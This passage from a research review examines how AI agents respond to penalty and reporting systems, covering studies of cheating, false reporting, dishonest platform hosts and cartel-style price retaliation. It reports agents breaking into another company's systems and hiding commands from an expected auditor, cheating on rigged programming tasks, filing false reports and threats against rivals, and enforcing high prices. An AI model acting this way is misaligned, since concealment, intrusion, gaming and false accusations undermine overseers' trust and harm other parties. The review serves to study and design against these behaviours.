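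In one incident, AI agents tried to hide their actions from an auditor they expected. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computer systems, after about 1,200 of them had coordinated through a shared message board. Hochberg recounts that the agents wrongly believed the test's scorer would audit their transcripts, and considered altering the record. Investigators found disguised commands in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, although OpenAI said the attempts it saw didn't affect the logs its own monitors read. The agents weren't hiding from one another, and the incident doesn't show that earlier penalties had taught them to hide.

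Telling agents about an auditor had the opposite effect in an experiment by Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), reported in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*. They gave 420 teams of three agents programming tasks that had no honest solution, and told the agents not to discuss their tasks. When a scripted fourth teammate said nothing, 62.9% of agents cheated, with rates from 0% to 100% depending on the model. Half of the teams also read that a human auditor reviewed their chat. Agents in those teams discussed their tasks in the chat more often than agents in the other teams (6.3% compared with 3.2%).

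Most of these posts pointed out the faulty test, and some addressed the team lead. The agents may have treated the auditor as someone to report the problem to, which is the behaviour Hochberg suggests rewarding. But the instructions announced no penalty, and the auditor read only the chat, not the programs, so Ozer and colleagues gave the agents little reason to conceal their cheating.

Results from single agents may also be a poor guide to groups. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), a model that seldom cheated alone cheated in nearly every case once the group's shared record showed a cheat that the system had accepted. Concealment might slow the spread of violations in a group, because agents can't copy what they don't see, but it would also give punishers less practice at recognising violations.

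Peers who keep learning might eventually detect hidden violations, as the learning monitor did. But that monitor saw the full record of the agent's actions and earned a reward for every confirmed accusation. Peers usually see less, and punishing may reduce their own reward, as it did in most of the games described earlier.

The planting game could provide a direct test. Its agents have an incentive to eat without planting, and they turn grey when they do. Researchers could let grey agents regain their colour by standing in a patch of water for a few steps, then train some populations with the punishing beam and others without it. Washing takes time that an agent could spend eating, so it should be rare in populations without the beam. If agents learned to wash only in populations with the beam, and still ate without planting, they would have learned concealment from the penalty.

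## Can agents turn the penalty system against one another?

An agent that expects a penalty can hide its violation, and if it competes with other agents, it can also try to get them penalised. If any agent can trigger a penalty by filing a report, a false report may remove a competitor. Ye and Steinhardt found that some language-model agents file false reports without being trained or told to.

### Reporting as a way to compete

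The agents worked in three simulated settings, each with written norms based on real policies:

- In a marketing setting, 16 to 64 agents advertise products, and 64 simulated users each vote for the post they like best.
- In a chatbot setting, agents answer the same request in pairs, and five simulated users choose the better answer.
- In a fishery, 4 to 20 agents share a lake where the fish grow back unless the agents catch too many.

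Agents could report one another in every round. According to their instructions, the platform might ban the reported agent. A banned agent earned nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds.

The researchers made half of the agents misaligned. In some runs, these agents came from a model fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code, none of which involved advertising, fish or reports. The other half came from the same model, fine-tuned on good advice and secure code. In other runs, the researchers used prompts instead. One prompt told agents to win at all costs, another also hinted that they could use the platform's rules to get rid of competitors, and a third told them outright to use reports for this.

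In the marketing setting, an agent can gain from a false report. If 16 agents share 64 votes equally, each gets 4 votes per round. If one is removed, each remaining agent gets about 4.27. The gain is small, but an agent loses nothing by filing a report, so it has no reason to leave reporting to others, even if the target has done nothing wrong.

### Why were reports more accurate in the fishery?

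In the marketing and chatbot settings, the fine-tuned misaligned agents' reports were false much more often than the good agents' reports. Some misaligned agents wrote down their motive; one planned to report a rival because the rival's post about a speaker might draw away its customers. In the fishery, however, the fine-tuned misaligned agents filed mostly accurate reports.

Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to what a reporter gains. An advertiser benefits from losing any competitor, honest or not. In the fishery, an agent that takes 80 fish harms the others more than one that takes 10, so even a selfish agent has reason to report the one that takes more.

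Reports may have been more accurate in the fishery for other reasons. Violations were more common there than in the marketing setting, so random reports would be right more often. In samples of transcripts, a judge model found violations by 55% of fishing agents and 31% of marketing agents. But it also found violations by 56% of chatbot agents, so the violation rate can't explain why reports were less accurate in the chatbot setting than in the fishery. Another possible reason is that fishing agents can see everyone's harvests, which makes overfishing easy to spot. Hiding the harvests would show how much this matters.

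Some agents still filed false reports when they could see the harvests. Agents prompted to win at all costs filed far more of them in the fishery than the fine-tuned agents did. When every report led to removal, the fishery lost most of its agents within three rounds.

In rare cases, misaligned fishing agents also threatened to report competitors to gain leverage over them, and misaligned advertisers asked other agents to report a third agent.

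The researchers counted a report as false if the judge model had not flagged its target. A check with a more expensive judge model showed that the first one missed 20–24% of violators, so some reports counted as false were probably accurate. The same error affects reports by good agents, so it is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two groups.

A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, showed the same pattern across the three settings. Doubling the fine-tuning data from 10,000 to 20,000 examples increased false reports by misaligned agents. The number of competitors made no clear difference. With 64 advertisers instead of 16, removing one raises each remaining advertiser's share by only about 0.02 votes, but an agent loses nothing by filing a report, so even this gain makes a false one worthwhile.

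None of this shows that penalties taught the agents to file false reports. The agents' weights stayed fixed during the simulation, and the researchers didn't test whether agents filed more false reports after seeing earlier reports succeed.

### What false reports do to deterrence

In the marketing and chatbot settings, the platform removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones when every report led to removal. The deterrence condition implies that penalties can't deter violations if complying doesn't protect an agent from being penalized.

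An accusation can cause harm even without a penalty. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* that falsely accused agents damaged their own correct work in up to 60% of runs.

### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five rules:

- **Immediate removal.** The platform removes every agent that somebody reports.
- **Checked reports.** A small language model reads the target's last three rounds of actions and the reporter's reason. The platform removes the target only if the model finds a clear violation.
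- **Removal of false reporters.** The platform checks reports in the same way, but removes the reporter if the check fails.
- **Reputation-weighted reports.** Every agent has a reliability score. The platform adds up the scores of those reporting a target and runs a check only when the total reaches a threshold.
- **Escalating deductions.** This works like reputation-weighted reports, but each further false report lowers the reporter's score by more than the last.

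For an agent with $v$ valid reports and $f$ false ones, the reliability score is

$$\rho = \frac{2+v}{3+v+\phi(f)},$$

where $\phi(f)$ is the total weight of the false reports. A new agent starts at 2/3, which is also the threshold for a check, so a single report from a newcomer is enough to trigger one.

With equal weights, $\phi(f)=f$. The researchers also considered giving false reports triple weight, so that $\phi(f)=3f$. With escalation, the first false report counts 3, the next 6, the next 9 and so on. For an agent with three valid and three false reports, the results are:

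| Weight of false reports | Score | Reports at this score needed for a check | Valid reports needed to offset five false ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5/9 = 0.56 | 2 | 10 |
| Triple | 5/15 = 0.33 | 2 | 30 |
| Escalating | 5/24 = 0.21 | 4 | 90 |

An agent can protect its score by mixing false reports with valid ones, unless penalties escalate. If a quarter of its reports are false and both kinds carry equal weight, its score settles at 0.75, which is higher than a newcomer's. If false reports carry triple weight, its score settles at 0.50. With escalation, its score keeps falling towards zero.

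But escalation also heavily penalizes honest agents that make mistakes. After 100 reports, ten of them wrong, an agent's score would be 0.89 with equal weights and only 0.36 with escalation. This would hardly matter in a 15-round simulation, but on a platform that runs for years, it would gradually silence the most active honest reporters unless old mistakes expired.

The agents never saw these scores. They saw a list of banned agents, but not who had reported whom or which reports had passed a check. A low score therefore works mainly by making an agent's reports count for less, and gives the agent little chance to learn not to file false reports.

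### Which rule worked best?

The researchers tested every rule in 12 settings, pairing each of the three environments with fine-tuned agents and with each of the three prompts. They scored each rule by how much faster it removed violators than compliant agents. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random. A rule that steadily removes violators at three times the rate of compliant agents scores 3.

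| Rule | Lowest score | Highest score | Settings in which it scored best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate removal | 0.74 | 3.14 | 0 |
| Checked reports | 0.92 | 5.07 | 2 |
| Removal of false reporters | 0.72 | 6.83 | 5 |
| Reputation-weighted reports | 1.25 | 7.65 | 1 |
| Escalating deductions | 1.77 | 4.47 | 4 |

Immediate removal did worse than chance in five settings. Checking reports helped in nearly every setting, but an agent that made a false report could try again in the next round without penalty. Checking also did worse than chance in the fishery when the prompt told agents to abuse reports.

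Removing false reporters worked best when prompts hinted at abuse or demanded it, because agents that filed many false reports were soon removed. It worked worst in the chatbot setting with fine-tuned agents, where it removed compliant agents faster than violators, since an honest agent could be removed for its own mistake or because of an error in the check. If the check wrongly rejects one accurate report in ten, an honest agent that files one report per round has only about a 21% chance of remaining after 15 rounds.

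This rule might also discourage honest reporting. In the 16-agent marketing example, a reporter gains 0.27 votes per round if its report succeeds but loses all 4 of its votes if the report is rejected. It could therefore expect to gain from an accurate report only if the check had at least a 94% chance of confirming it. The experiment doesn't test this effect, because the instructions didn't warn agents that they could be removed for a false report.

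Escalating deductions came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings, and their scores never fell close to chance. They also needed less checking than the checked-reports rule in eight settings. Ye and Steinhardt recommend them when a designer doesn't know what kind of misbehaviour to expect. But small differences between scores mean little. In the marketing setting with fine-tuned agents, for example, escalating deductions scored 2.76 over eight runs but 3.40 over four follow-up runs.

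The score also doesn't measure how many violators a rule catches. A rule that steadily removes 10% of violators and 2% of compliant agents scores the same as one that removes 50% and 10%. More importantly for deterrence, the study measures who is removed, not whether anyone reforms.

### When the judge is dishonest

All five rules assume that whoever runs the platform is honest. Hyland-Wood and colleagues dropped this assumption in the fourth study of their simulated town. They divided the ten agents among three organisations, one of which hosted the platform. The host kept the only log, judged every report and ran the software that blocked crimes.

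In one version, the host cheated by letting its own agents' crimes through and deleting them from the log. Every four game hours, one of its agents also falsely accused an agent from another organisation of intimidation. The researchers scripted the cheating, so the study shows what a dishonest operator can do but not what a model would choose to do.

Anchor, the agent whose profile calls for conflict, belonged to the host's organisation and committed 71 crimes over five runs of two game days each. Agents filed 42 complaints, and the host upheld none of them. The host upheld all 55 of its own false reports, so innocent agents in the other organisations received nearly two penalties each per run. Anchor committed 39 of its crimes against agents in the host's own organisation, who filed 15 of the rejected complaints.

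In another version, each organisation kept its own copy of a signed record. No organisation could approve its own agents' actions, and the host's word alone wasn't enough to prove a report. The host tried the same tricks, but no crime took effect and none of the 55 false reports succeeded. The design guarantees this result when only one organisation cheats. The researchers didn't test two organisations working together against the third.

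Agents in the other two organisations kept filing complaints even though these had no effect. They filed 3 on the first day and 24 on the second, while crimes against them rose from 11 to 21. They attempted only 5 crimes against the host's agents, compared with 6 when the host was honest, and nobody proposed removing any of the host's agents. The researchers had expected the victims to retaliate and to stop filing complaints.

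Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that agents can't currently be relied on to notice or correct a dishonest host. That may be too strong. Agents repeatedly read in the prompt that "a reported crime is proven from the record", which gave them a reason to keep reporting. They also read that the software blocked crimes, and they had rarely attempted any in the earlier studies. A fairer test would leave out the assurance about reports and let agents vote for a new host.

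Reporting can be risky even when the judge is honest, because offenders in the earlier studies committed further crimes against agents that had reported them.

### Do agents punish cooperators on purpose?

Agents may punish cooperators even when they gain nothing by it. In Dasgupta and Musolesi's prisoner's dilemma experiments, agents often punished cooperators early in training. The researchers note that competition for partners could encourage this, because an agent may look more attractive if its rivals look worse.

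In the simulation, punishing a cooperator damaged only the punisher's reputation, so the early punishments of cooperators look like mistakes. To test for a competitive motive, researchers could let each punishment damage the target's reputation and see whether agents start to single out popular partners for punishment.

Revenge is another possible motive. In human experiments, free-riders sometimes punish the contributors who punished them. Teo considered whether revenge could explain why agents of three model sizes punished high contributors more in the public goods game. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, agents who contributed 10 more tokens received about 6 more units of punishment.

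Teo found almost no correlation (−0.13 to 0.12) between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next. But this is weak evidence against revenge, because the agents may not have known that anyone had punished them, and the prompts promised punishers anonymity.

The first-round results are more convincing. At two of the three model sizes, agents punished high contributors more than low contributors in the first round, before they had anything to avenge. Teo suggests that they target the most conspicuous contributor. This explanation may not apply to every model, because agents of the third size did the opposite in the first round and punished high contributors more only over the whole game.

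### Retaliation that protects a harmful norm

Punishment that falls only on agents that break the group's norm can also do harm if that norm is harmful, as when sellers retaliate against price cuts.

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning teaches small language models to retaliate in this way. Tran and Yu copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price, and compared its rival's next price in the two versions. A seller maximizing only its current profit would also lower its price, by about 0.4 for every 1 its rival cuts, so they looked for a larger response that made the original cut unprofitable.

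What a model learned depended on its training partner:

| Training partner | What the model learned | Response to a forced 10% cut by its own copy |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | A fixed markup, close to the competitive price | None or almost none |
| A seller that copies its last price | To keep its price near the monopoly level | None |
| A seller that keeps undercutting | To match price cuts | A full match in the run examined most closely |

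When paired with their own copies, models trained against the price-copying seller could earn the same high profits as models trained against the undercutting seller. But they had learned not to cut prices because the price-copying seller would match the cut. Their own copies wouldn't have punished one, so either seller could have gained by undercutting the other. Models trained against the undercutting seller could enforce high prices, though a 10% cut was unprofitable in only four of nine training runs.

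Even these models didn't learn the most effective punishment. A longer price war would have deterred the undercutting seller and been profitable for the model, but the models rarely tried one during training. When Tran and Yu forced price wars into the training, the models learned to wage them, but in three of four runs they did so mostly in situations like those where the researchers had forced them.
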